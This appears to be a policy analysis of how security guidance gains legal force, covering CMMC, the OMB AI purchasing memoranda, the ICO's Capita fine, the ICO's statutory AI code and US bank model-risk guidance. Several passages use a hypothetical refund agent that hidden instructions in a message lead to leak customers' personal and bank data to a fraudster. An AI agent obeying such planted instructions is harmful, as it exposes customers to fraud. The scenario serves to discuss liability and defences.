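The department had already designed a programme to deal with this problem. It set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, simplified it after complaints about cost and complexity, and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025. CMMC mostly adds ways of checking requirements that contractors already had to meet. It has three levels:

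- Level 1 is for firms with basic contract information. They assess themselves every year against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 is for firms with controlled unclassified information. They must meet the 110 requirements in SP 800-171. Some may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years.
- Level 3 is for the most sensitive of this information. It adds 24 requirements from another NIST publication, and government assessors do the checking.

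The department planned to rely on self-assessment in the first year (Phase I). Phase II would have made outside certification a condition of winning many contracts from 10 November 2026.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase II. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites "prohibitive compliance costs" and says that the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the department relied on Small Business Administration estimates that each certification would cost a small business $593,800 if it needed an outside assessor and about $388,600 if it could assess itself.

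These are large sums for small firms. The lower estimate is more than half of what the Navy paid LOGZONE under its two contracts. The estimates differ by $205,200, about a third of the higher one, which suggests that outside assessment is not the main expense. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of firms may differ in other ways, but a small business would apparently still face most of the cost after the suspension. In 2021 the department itself estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

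Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave a different reason in September. She said that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment only shows how a firm was doing on the day. She also said that CMMC did not address how to protect a manufacturing line. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they apply at least as much to self-assessment, which the department kept. A firm's own score also reflects only the day of the assessment, and no independent assessor has checked it.

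In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. GAO had raised a more practical problem in March, four months before the suspension. The department had not planned what to do if there were too few private assessors to certify everyone who needed it. Waivers could have let contracts go ahead, but GAO warned that frequent waivers might undermine the programme.

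The department gave a task force 60 days to review CMMC and asked contractors for their views. More than 1,100 responded, and Davies said that over half favoured pausing the programme and reforming it to some degree. According to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026), the department asked, among other things, which SP 800-171 controls deliver "meaningful risk reduction". It had started writing the list into contracts about ten years earlier, and had made all 110 requirements compulsory without settling which did the most good.

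The suspension became harder to reverse on 3 September, when the department issued a class deviation, an order that changes its purchasing rules without the usual rulemaking. Contracting officers must now remove outside certification requirements from both new and existing contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme's long-standing problems.

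CMMC still exists. Kiteworks says the September order makes the CMMC clause automatic in contracts involving protected information from 10 November 2028. It calls this a two-year delay, but the schedule KPMG (2025) summarised before the programme began already had the final phase starting on that date, 36 months after November 2025.

Meanwhile, contractors must keep following SP 800-171 and posting their scores, and the government can still send its own assessors. The Justice Department can bring more cases like LOGZONE's, since that case did not depend on CMMC. Contractors who would have needed a certificate from November 2026 can now attest to their own compliance, as LOGZONE did.

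### Federal rules for buying AI

The federal government's general rules for buying AI are much less specific. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-22. Agencies must use contract terms that prohibit suppliers from training their commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Agencies must also avoid becoming so dependent on one supplier that they cannot switch.

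The memorandum adds requirements when the AI is "high-impact", meaning that an agency uses its output as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Under a companion memorandum, M-25-21, the agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it once it is in use. The supplier must give the agency enough information and access to do this.

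In December 2025 OMB added memorandum M-26-04, which covers large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. It requires contracts to say that a model must be truthful and ideologically neutral. The supplier must provide at least its acceptable use policy, documentation about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs.

Both purchasing memoranda mostly require a supplier to provide documents, and the agency decides whether they are good enough. Unlike under clause 7012, the supplier does not have to implement a numbered list of NIST requirements or post a score before it can win a contract. An agency could still write NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into a particular contract.

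The False Claims Act applies to these contracts too. Suppose a company sells a federal agency a refund agent like the online retailer's and states in its documentation that it tested the agent against instructions hidden in messages. If the company knows it never ran those tests, its invoices could be false claims. A vaguer promise would be harder to enforce. Government assessors could show that LOGZONE lacked specific controls, but they would struggle to prove that a company knew its model was not "neutral".

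Congress wants something closer to the defence model for military AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, drawing on NIST's publications, and to apply it to contractors through DFARS. The department must also build on its existing cybersecurity programmes, including CMMC, which it partly suspended seven months after the act became law.

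## Security guidance in the ICO's fine against Capita

LOGZONE had promised the US Navy that it would meet a list of NIST requirements. The ICO doesn't need a promise like this, because British data protection law already requires organisations that handle personal data to keep it secure. The law doesn't list the precautions, so the ICO has to decide which ones an organisation should have taken. On 15 October 2025 it fined two companies in the Capita group a total of £14 million and based much of its reasoning on guidance that neither company had a legal duty to follow.

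### The attack and the fine

Capita runs outsourced services for businesses and public bodies, including administration for more than 600 pension schemes. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives a timeline of the attack. At 7.52 am on 22 March 2023, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, and Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert at 8.00. By 12.21 pm the attacker had logged in with a domain administrator account, which controls a whole section of the network. Capita's staff did not isolate the employee's computer until 24 March, 58 hours after the alert, and by then the attacker had access elsewhere on the network. On 29 and 30 March the attacker copied files containing data on 6,656,037 people, including bank details, passport scans or health information for some of them. The attacker then released ransomware on Capita's systems.

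The ICO fined the parent company, Capita plc, as a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It fined Capita Pension Solutions as a processor, which handles data on other organisations' behalf. In April 2025 it had proposed fines of £25 million and £20 million. The final notice contains a fresh calculation:

| Stage | Capita plc | Capita Pension Solutions |
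|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | £96.9m (4% of group turnover) | £48.4m (2% of group turnover) |
| Starting point, based on seriousness | £38.7m (40% of maximum) | £31.5m (65% of maximum) |
| After aggravating and mitigating factors | £32.9m | £25.2m |
| After a 65% cut to keep the fines proportionate | £11.5m | £8.8m |
| After settlement | £8m | £6m |

Before the 65% cut, the total was £58.1 million, more than the £45 million the ICO had proposed. The ICO made the cut because it was fining one group twice for the same facts, and because of Capita's finances and its admission of liability. HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches* ranks the final fine among the ICO's largest for a cyber breach, below British Airways' fine of roughly £20 million. It was still only about 0.6% of the group's yearly turnover.

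The ICO accepted that it had no evidence of significant actual harm to the people whose data the attacker took. It could still fine Capita because the potential for harm was enough.

### What "appropriate" security means

Article 32 of the UK GDPR, the main British data protection law, requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures". In choosing them, an organisation must consider the state of the art, the cost, what it does with the data, and how likely and severe any harm to people would be. The state of the art refers to the precautions that are available and known to work. The ICO treated published guidance as evidence of what Capita should have been doing, and the range of products on sale as evidence that Capita could have done it.

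The same article covers a dentist's surgery and a company that handles millions of pensions, and Parliament would have to keep amending it if it named technologies. But an organisation can't tell from wording this open whether its security is good enough. The ICO acknowledged that it had to exercise its "judgement, as a regulator". If it had relied on that alone, Capita could have complained that the ICO had invented a standard after the attack. Guidance that other bodies had already written helped the ICO to answer that complaint, much as the playground guidelines supported the family's expert in *Elledge*.

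The ICO listed five outside sources:

- guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security advisers, including the Cyber Essentials scheme
- the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit organisation
- ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security
- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework
- MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use

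Capita could not easily dismiss all of these documents as irrelevant. It held ISO 27001 accreditation, and at the end of 2022 it had decided to align its security with NIST's framework. The ICO also cited Microsoft's advice on the Microsoft software that ran Capita's network. The ICO cited only the recommendations it found Capita had not followed, so the notice does not show how well Capita followed any of these documents as a whole.

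The ICO cited version 8.1 of the CIS Controls, which came out in June 2024, more than a year after the attack, but pointed out that the controls it relied on, for administrator accounts and security testing, had been in the document since 2015. That argument works for advice that has barely changed in a decade, but it would be harder to make for advice on AI agents.

Businesses soon heard that the guidance mattered. Ropes & Gray's *UK’s ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security*, a law firm's note for company lawyers, highlighted the ICO's emphasis on established frameworks. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) referred readers to the NCSC's website and Cyber Essentials for help.

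### Tiered administrator accounts

One recommendation shows how advice became part of the legal standard. When someone logs in to a Windows computer on a network like Capita's, the computer keeps a scrambled version of the password in its memory. An attacker who controls that computer can copy the scrambled password and use it to log in elsewhere. An attacker who takes over an ordinary laptop may therefore get control of the network if an administrator with broad access has ever logged in to that laptop.

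Tiering prevents this by confining each administrator account to one layer of the network. Administrators use one set of accounts only on the central servers, and separate accounts with fewer privileges to manage the laptops. Capita had no tiering. It could not establish how the attacker had obtained the administrator account, but the ICO found traces of password theft and thought this was the likely route.

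The NCSC first published advice on 8 February 2018 that told organisations to give each account the minimum access it needs "wherever possible" and recommended tiers for administrators. The ICO found that Capita broke the law from 25 May 2018, 106 days later, until 31 March 2023. It wrote that the 2018 advice "clearly lays out the standard that should be met", although the NCSC's wording was softer.

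The short gap between the two dates is partly a coincidence. The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, and the ICO found no evidence that Capita had ever had suitable protection, so the infringement began that day. Microsoft had published similar recommendations by 2014, so the advice was not new. The ICO accepted that tiering a network of Capita's size would be complex and potentially costly, but it did not explain how much of the work Capita should have finished by 25 May 2018. It weighed the cost against the benefits and Capita's resources in general terms, without publishing any figures.

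The case against Capita rested on guidance and also on penetration tests that Capita had paid for, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The testers reported the same problem in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023, and recommended tiered accounts. Capita fixed one of the reported weaknesses on 22 March 2023, the day the attack began, and had still not fixed another. It could not show that anyone had ever tested the systems from which the attacker took the data. The testers' warnings were about Capita's own network, so they were much stronger evidence than a general recommendation from the NCSC.

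The ICO faulted Capita for lacking tiering and tight control of powerful accounts "or equivalent", so a company that had stopped attackers from spreading by another method could have defended its choice.

But the guidance also helped increase the fine. The ICO found the breach negligent, partly because Capita plc should have known from clear guidance how important these protections were. That finding helped put the breach in the most serious category, where the starting point for a fine is at least 20% of the legal maximum.

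### Capita's own targets for answering alerts

The ICO's other main finding was that Capita responded too slowly to security alerts. The guidance was less useful here. NIST, the NCSC and others recommended a quick response, but the ICO acknowledged that no standard specified how many hours a company could take.

Capita's own target was to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour. In every month since November 2022 it had done so for fewer than 30% of them, and in January 2023 for only 19%. It often had only one analyst on shift. The 58-hour response in March was an extreme example of a problem that senior managers already knew about.

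Capita objected that these were internal targets, not a "regulatory or contractual obligation", and that the ICO had exceeded its remit by commenting on them. It said it had set them high to encourage better performance and usually promised its clients less. The ICO replied that Article 32 covers organisational measures as well as technical ones, so it had to examine how Capita's procedures worked in practice. To check whether the target was unusual, the ICO also looked at 16 comparable services on a government purchasing website. Their response times ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged about 68 minutes.

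This comparison answers much of Capita's objection, because Capita would have failed even if the ICO had ignored the target and applied the slowest of the 16 response times. The attacker needed more than four hours to get the administrator account, and the ICO found that a response within that time would probably have contained the attack.

The target did, however, affect how long the ICO found the breach had lasted. The ICO dated this part of the breach from 1 September 2022 because Capita's records showed that it had been missing its targets since then. If a company had no targets, the ICO would have less evidence of when a breach like this began.

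That gives companies an incentive to weaken their policies. Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements* (2025) includes "operating in line with organisational policies" among the lessons of the case, and a company can do that by improving its performance or by lowering its targets. The ICO's market comparison limits how far a company can lower them, because a target of two days would have looked inadequate beside the others. But a company could still reasonably decide not to write down an ambitious target that it might miss.

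### Capita's settlement and the DSG case

Capita could have challenged this use of guidance in the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against ICO fines. By June 2025, it had accepted that its security was not appropriate and was mainly disputing the size of the fine. In October it made full admissions and agreed not to appeal, and the ICO cut the total from £20.3 million to £14 million. A discount of about 31% gives a company a strong incentive not to challenge the ICO's reasoning. The notice shows how the ICO interprets Article 32, but it does not bind a tribunal or a court.

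The settlement also did not resolve an argument about the ICO's own guidance. Capita complained that the ICO had calculated the fine under guidance published in March 2024, a year after the attack. The ICO answered that its power to fine came from legislation that had not changed since 2018, and that the new guidance only explained in more detail how it made its assessment.

DSG Retail, the company behind Currys PC World and Dixons Travel, did contest its fine. Between July 2017 and April 2018, attackers collected details of about 5.6 million payment cards from its tills. In January 2020 the ICO fined it £500,000, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998. That Act also required "appropriate" security measures in light of the available technology and the cost.

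The ICO had listed ten failings, and several of its points based on guidance did badly once DSG challenged them. The First-tier Tribunal's *DSG Retail Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2023) records how its case changed:

- The ICO had cited Microsoft guidance from 2014 to argue that DSG should have separated its tills from the rest of its network. It later accepted that its reasons were flawed, although it still thought that separation would have made the attack harder. DSG's expert, Professor Paul Dorey, reported that few companies used this arrangement because it was complex and expensive.
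- It had treated a firewall on each device as a requirement of PCI-DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. It withdrew that claim.
- It stopped relying on its complaint that DSG had not configured its systems according to industry guidance.

The ICO's lawyer still argued that PCI-DSS was a helpful benchmark and that Cyber Essentials set a minimum for systems connected to the internet. But the ICO's own investigator accepted that a company could fall short of PCI-DSS without breaking data protection law.

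According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the tribunal upheld the finding that DSG had breached its security duty but halved the fine to £250,000. Slaughter and May's *Lessons for controllers from DSG v Information Commissioner* (2022) emphasises how much the decision left to organisations' own judgement. The tribunal tentatively suggested that the ICO should have "sought external expert views" on such technical evidence. Slaughter and May report that the tribunal's approach to PCI-DSS followed a 2017 case about the supermarket Morrisons. In that case, the High Court held that a company does not breach its duty merely by leaving an available safeguard unused, because the safeguard may cost too much for what it achieves. By the same reasoning, departing from guidance would be evidence of a breach, but not proof.

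The Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside on a different point, holding that card numbers without names were not personal data in the attackers' hands. In February 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed this in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, so the original ruling could still change. The Court of Appeal decided which data a company has to protect, but not which measures are appropriate. Peykova (2026), in *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner [2026] EWCA Civ 140* quotes Lord Justice Warby's description of a duty to take proportionate steps against risk, "not to guarantee a particular outcome". A company can therefore argue that a recommended precaution was disproportionate, but this doesn't settle how much weight the recommendation itself should carry.

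### If an AI agent leaks personal data

Suppose a message containing hidden instructions makes the online retailer's refund agent send customers' names, addresses and bank details to a fraudster. The ICO could use its own AI guidance, but it could also make a case without any advice written for AI agents. The administrator account in the Capita attack was a service account, meaning one used by software rather than a person, and the retailer's agent would probably use a similar account to reach customer records. Microsoft's advice was to give service accounts only the access that their task requires. If the agent could read every customer's record when it needed only one order at a time, the ICO could cite that old advice against the retailer. Following the advice would also make the agent safer in this case, because it would limit the records that the agent could leak.

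The ICO could also ask for the retailer's own test reports, as it did with Capita's. A small retailer would have a better argument about cost than Capita did, since the ICO expects more of large, well-resourced organisations. But the retailer couldn't defend itself by showing that the agent had leaked only order numbers that meant nothing to the fraudster, because after the DSG appeal it is enough that the retailer can identify the customers from them. In *DSG v ICO cyber security obligations under UK data protection law*, HSF Kramer expects the same reasoning to apply under the current law.

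A supplier that runs the agent and handles customers' data for the retailer could face a separate fine. Article 32 applies to processors too, and the ICO fined Capita Pension Solutions £6 million even though its parent company was mainly responsible for the security measures.

The benchmark for answering alerts would suit AI agents less well. Capita's attacker needed more than four hours to get the administrator account, so an analyst who responded within an hour could probably have stopped the attack. An agent with access to the whole customer database might send out thousands of records in minutes. A retailer that copied the usual one-hour target could meet it and still lose all the data, so software that automatically cuts off the agent's access would protect it better. The ICO criticised Capita for lacking that kind of automatic response, and for an agent it would matter far more than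 the number of analysts on shift.

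## The ICO's AI guidance and the statutory code that follows it

The ICO built its case against Capita mostly on advice that other bodies had written about ordinary computer networks. Its own advice on AI dates from July 2020, and organisations may ignore the parts that go beyond the law. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI. Courts will have to take that code into account.

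### Audits of recruitment tools and the Snap inquiry

The ICO wrote the 2020 guidance as part of a framework for auditing AI systems, intended for its own auditors and investigators. An organisation facing an audit therefore had a reason to follow even the good practice that the law did not require, because an auditor might ask about it.

In November 2024 the ICO published the results of its voluntary audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. The ICO didn't have to prove a breach or defend its reasoning before a tribunal, so no judge considered whether the recommendations were worth their cost.

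Those audits covered suppliers. In March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment Rewired*, its research on the employers who use such tools. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the ICO found that many employers were probably letting software make decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement, and that several did not realise or acknowledge this. Employers can clearly still use a well-audited tool carelessly, though the findings don't show that the audits failed, since the two exercises looked at different organisations.

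The law requires an organisation to assess the risks in writing before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. According to the ICO's AI guidance, most uses of AI fall into this category. The ICO investigated whether Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had met this duty when it launched a chatbot called My AI in 2023. That October, the ICO provisionally found that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to its users, including children aged 13 to 17. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case without a fine in May 2024.

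### The 2026 regulations

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to order the ICO to write codes of practice. Ministers used this power to make regulations (SI 2026/425) that require a code on AI and automated decision-making. According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, they made the regulations on 16 April and laid them before Parliament on 21 April.

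The regulations impose a duty on the ICO but not on deployers. The ICO must give guidance on good practice in handling personal data when organisations develop or use AI and automated decision-making. The guidance must also cover children's data, which the campaign group 5Rights had sought for years, according to its *New UK data law*.

The regulations do not define AI. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that nobody had agreed on a definition and that leaving it out would let the ICO decide which issues to cover. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he called ICO codes "authoritative, non-binding guidance" on duties that already exist. This omission should help the code to last, because ministers won't have to amend the regulations whenever a new kind of agent appears, but it also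 means that Parliament has approved a code without knowing much about what it will contain.

Parliament did not examine the regulations very closely either. According to UK Parliament's record, they went through the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House votes them down. Two scrutiny committees considered them about a week after they came into force.

The code will get more scrutiny. The ICO must publish a draft and set up a panel to consider it, made up of experts and people the code is likely to affect. If the ICO rejects one of the panel's recommendations, it must publish its reasons. The ICO must also assess the code's likely impact. The minister then lays the final text before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to block it.

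### What a statutory code changes in law

Section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets out the legal effect of the ICO's statutory codes. They have more force than the Highway Code, but breaking one still does not by itself make an organisation liable.

| | Ordinary ICO guidance | Highway Code | Statutory ICO code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a breach enough for liability? | No | No | No |
| Can a party use it in court? | Yes, if the court finds it relevant | Yes, by statute | Yes, by statute |
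| Must the court take it into account? | No | The statute only lets a party rely on it | Yes, if it is relevant and was in force at the time |
| Must the ICO take it into account? | No statute requires this | Does not apply | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Can Parliament block it? | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the code recommends that an AI agent have access only to the customer records it needs for its task. The online retailer ignores this, its refund agent leaks the whole customer database, and a customer sues. The judge must consider the recommendation if it appears relevant, even if no expert has vouched for it. The retailer can still argue that the restriction would have cost too much or that it had protected the records in another way, and the judge may agree.

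Section 127 applies to "any proceedings" before a court or tribunal, not only to claims under data protection law. If the customer sued for negligence instead, the judge would have to consider the code wherever it was relevant to what a careful retailer would have done.

The rule also protects organisations in two ways. Because the ICO must take the code into account, a retailer that followed it can cite it in its defence during an investigation. And the duty to consider a provision applies only to events that happened while the provision was in force. In the Capita case, by contrast, the ICO cited a version of security advice that was published more than a year after the attack. A court could still consider later material, but section 127 would not require it to.

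The Children's Code, which covers online services that children are likely to use, has already been through this process. Section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* required the ICO to write it and to consider children's different needs at different ages. The code has 15 standards, including high privacy settings by default. It came into force in September 2020, and the ICO gave companies 12 months to adapt, the longest transition the Act allowed.

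Several large platforms changed their services shortly before that period ended. In the summer of 2021 Instagram began making new accounts private by default for younger teenagers, and YouTube turned off autoplay for users under 18. American politicians were pressing the same companies at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the code alone. The ICO could also punish companies without the code. In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data in a period that ended in July 2020, before the code came into force.

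The AI code is late. In its June 2025 strategy, the ICO promised to publish it within a year, as Pinsent Masons' *UK AI code facilitate automated decision making* reported. Early in 2026, Slaughter and May still expected it that year, according to the firm's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. By August 2026, Arnold & Porter did not expect it to take effect until 2027. The ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in November 2026.

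The ICO consulted on draft guidance on automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May. The 2025 Act had loosened the rules on these decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO described the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a right to challenge decisions. Arnold & Porter call the draft the clearest sign of the ICO's thinking. They say that under the draft, human involvement counts as "meaningful" only if a person actively reviews a decision before it takes effect. A member of staff who approves every refusal the agent suggests would probably not meet that test.

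### How law firms presented the ICO's report on agents

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on agentic AI. On its last page, *Next steps*, the ICO describes the contents as "early-stage thinking" and tells readers not to treat them as "ICO guidance or an explanation of our regulatory expectations". The ICO had good reason to be cautious, because many uses of agents were still "unproven or at the development stage", as it noted on the report's main page.

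Some law firms respected the ICO's disclaimer. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) told readers that the ICO was not setting out detailed or prescriptive views on how to reduce the risks. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, also repeated the disclaimer, but it ended each part of its summary with "Takeaways", several of which begin with phrases such as "The ICO recommends" or "The ICO advises". A reader who skipped the introduction could easily mistake these for official guidance.

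Some of the takeaways restate the law. If software alone makes a decision with a serious effect on someone, the organisation has to tell that person, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Other takeaways are only ideas, such as letting users choose which databases an agent can reach, or requiring human approval before it opens personal information. Calling both kinds recommendations makes the legal duties look optional and the ideas look firmer than the ICO intended.

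Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* is a milder example. The firm acknowledged that the ICO's report was not formal regulation, but it also wrote that "the ICO's message is clear": organisations must understand and manage the data protection implications before deploying agents widely. The advice is sensible, and much of it follows from existing law. But the ICO calls the report early thinking about speculative risks, so describing its message as clear seems too strong.

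Advisers have an incentive to write like this. Clients pay to be told what to do, and a lawyer looks worse for leaving out a precaution that later proves important than for recommending an unnecessary one, which the client pays for.

The advice can then gain force without further action by the ICO. Suppose the retailer's lawyers turn human approval into a checklist item, and the retailer copies it into its AI policy. Other retailers do the same. If the retailer later skips the approval step and its agent leaks data, the ICO can point to the retailer's own policy and to its competitors' practice. The ICO used both kinds of evidence against Capita, whose internal targets for answering security alerts became part of the case. The ICO would not have to mention the January report, so the report's disclaimer would do little to protect the retailer.

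There is no sign yet that a court or the ICO has used the report's ideas against anyone in this way. If someone cited the report itself, the retailer could give a strong answer by producing the disclaimer. The danger comes from checklists that copy the report's ideas, because they seldom record that those ideas came from an exploratory paper.

But the law firms were right about where the ICO was heading. On 8 October 2026, nine months after the disclaimer, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each of the call's six themes has a part headed "Our expectations". The call doesn't bind anyone, but a company that had treated the January report as a preview would have been better prepared than one that had taken the disclaimer literally.

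Less than three weeks after the new document appeared, a technology consultant had turned it into another checklist. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, published on 26 October, Heaton (2026) offers the document's six themes as a self-check for any business. The ICO had asked how organisations were coping to help it form its own view, but a small business could read the same themes as a list of things it should already have done.

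The contents page of the Privacy Laws & Business newsletter *UK Report November 2026* (2026) lists an article on what to expect from the AI code and another headed "Agentic AI needs a purpose-drift register". So companies were already getting advice on a code that the ICO had not finished.

### Plans for agent guidance and for buyers

The ICO also plans guidance on agentic AI. In January 2026, two ministers wrote to ask it for a plan by the end of May to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". In its reply, the ICO listed this guidance and the statutory code among its work for 2026/27.

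The call for evidence indicates what that guidance might cover. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, eight of them about transparency and five about security. The ICO asks how organisations keep one user's data separate from another's, and how they record each agent's actions in a log that nobody can secretly alter. It also asks what developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal responsibilities. After a fraud, a reliable log would show the retailer which customers' records the agent had opened, although it would not stop the agent from opening them.

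The ICO acknowledged in the same document that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and that organisations would also need technical solutions. It still holds organisations responsible for compliance in the meantime. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, has said that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

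Help with buying AI tools may matter more to a small retailer than advice on building agents. The ICO plans a "transparency resource" to help organisations check data protection when they buy off-the-shelf, cloud-based AI tools. Carey reports in *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* that the resource is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses and public bodies. The retailer could use it to ask a supplier what data the agent stores and whether the supplier will train its models on customers' messages.

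Knowing what to ask gives a small buyer little power to insist on an answer or better terms. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. The ICO's resource could add to the retailer's burden. If the ICO publishes a list of questions for buyers and the retailer never asks them, the list becomes evidence of carelessness, while a large supplier can still refuse to answer.

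### Whether a code should cover agents

A code would give deployers more certainty than they have now. The October call for evidence builds on four separate sets of ICO guidance, which cover AI and data protection, explaining AI decisions, generative AI, and foundation models. WiredGov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* (2026) reports that the ICO has committed to replacing separate guidance like this with a single set of rules for developing or using AI. A single set would most help deployers without a legal department, such as small retailers.

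The process for making the code is also better than the way a law firm's checklist gains force. People affected by the code can object to a draft, the ICO has to explain why if it rejects the panel's advice, and Parliament can refuse the final version. Nobody consulted the retailer before its lawyers turned the January report into a list of takeaways. If the code left out agents, advice about them would still become a standard, but advisers, insurers and nervous compliance departments would control more of the process.

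The main drawback of a statutory code is that it takes a long time to produce. The ICO promised one in June 2025, and Arnold & Porter expected it to take effect no earlier than the start of 2027, about 18 months later. In the British government's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete doubled every five months. If that continued, the tasks would be about 12 times as long after 18 months. The code's advice on how closely staff should watch an agent could be out of date before it took effect.

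Changing a statutory code is also slow. According to a Mondaq article on children's data, any update to the Children's Code must go before Parliament, and the ICO's revisions were still to come in 2026, six years after the code took effect. The ICO can revise ordinary guidance without going to Parliament, but it has not been especially quick at that either. It last made a major update to its AI guidance in March 2023, before most businesses had heard of AI agents.

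Courts would have to take an outdated provision into account where relevant until the ICO amended it, even though it would not bind the retailer. If the code recommended human approval for large refunds and a payout cap later made those checks almost useless, many firms would still pay for them just to avoid having to justify stopping.

The case for a code is much stronger for automated decisions than for agents. The law on automated decisions is already fairly detailed, and the ICO has consulted on its interpretation of that law and studied how employers use automated tools. In November, it was still asking 30 questions about agents. The ICO could put the more durable principles for agents in the code, such as giving an agent access only to the data it needs and making clear which company is responsible for the agent. Advice on log formats or how often a person should approve an agent's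 actions would fit better in ordinary guidance, which the ICO could withdraw as soon as it stopped being useful.

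## Model risk guidance for US banks, 2011 to 2026

The ICO's code will get its legal weight from an Act of Parliament. US banks came to treat a piece of guidance as compulsory without such an Act, because regulators' examiners visit them and can ask about it. Two regulators published the guidance, on managing statistical models, in 2011, and some small banks came to follow a requirement that it did not contain. The regulators replaced it in April 2026 and excluded AI agents from the new version.

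### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. It is usually known by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises many banks and their parent companies, and the OCC, part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises other banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

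The guidance covers models that turn data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The agencies worried that a model might be wrong, or that a bank might use a sound model for a purpose it didn't suit.

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict mortgage defaults. Under the guidance, the developers should write down what the model is for, justify its theory and data, and test it with extreme inputs, such as a steep fall in house prices. People who neither built the model nor use it should then validate it by checking that the design makes sense, monitoring the model in use and comparing its forecasts with what happened. If it predicted that 2% of loans would default and 5% did, the bank should find out why. If staff keep overriding the model and do better than it does, it probably needs rebuilding.

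The agencies called the underlying principle "effective challenge". The people checking a model need technical skill, a reason to look for faults and enough standing in the bank to get the faults fixed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer might find a serious error but be unable to get it fixed. The agencies therefore also expected the board to oversee the system, the bank to keep an inventory of its models, and internal auditors to check that the validators had done their work. A bank that bought a model still had to validate its own use of it, even if the supplier kept the code secret.

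The agencies acknowledged that much of this was already common practice, but they also wrote that all banks should make their policies consistent with the "supervisory expectations contained in this guidance". A supervisory expectation is a practice that examiners expect of a regulated firm even though no rule requires it.

### How an examination turns advice into an expectation

The Federal Reserve inspects banks on site, monitors them from a distance and keeps full-time examiners at the largest ones, according to *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a legal opinion from GAO, Congress's audit office. A bank therefore knows that examiners will return, whereas a retailer that ignores official advice may never hear about it again unless something goes wrong.

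Suppose a small bank buys six models from suppliers and validates each one every three years. Before an examination, the examiners ask for a list of the bank's models and the date each was last validated. The request is reasonable, but the bank can also infer from it what a good answer would be. If an examiner tells the managers that three years seems too long, the managers may change the policy immediately.

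An examiner who finds a weakness in how a bank manages its models can criticise it in writing, usually as a "matter requiring attention", which describes the weakness and tells the bank to correct it. The bank commits to a plan and a deadline, and examiners later check whether it has done the work. If it hasn't, they can lower its supervisory rating, which can raise its deposit insurance premiums and hold up a merger. The regulator may eventually take formal enforcement action.

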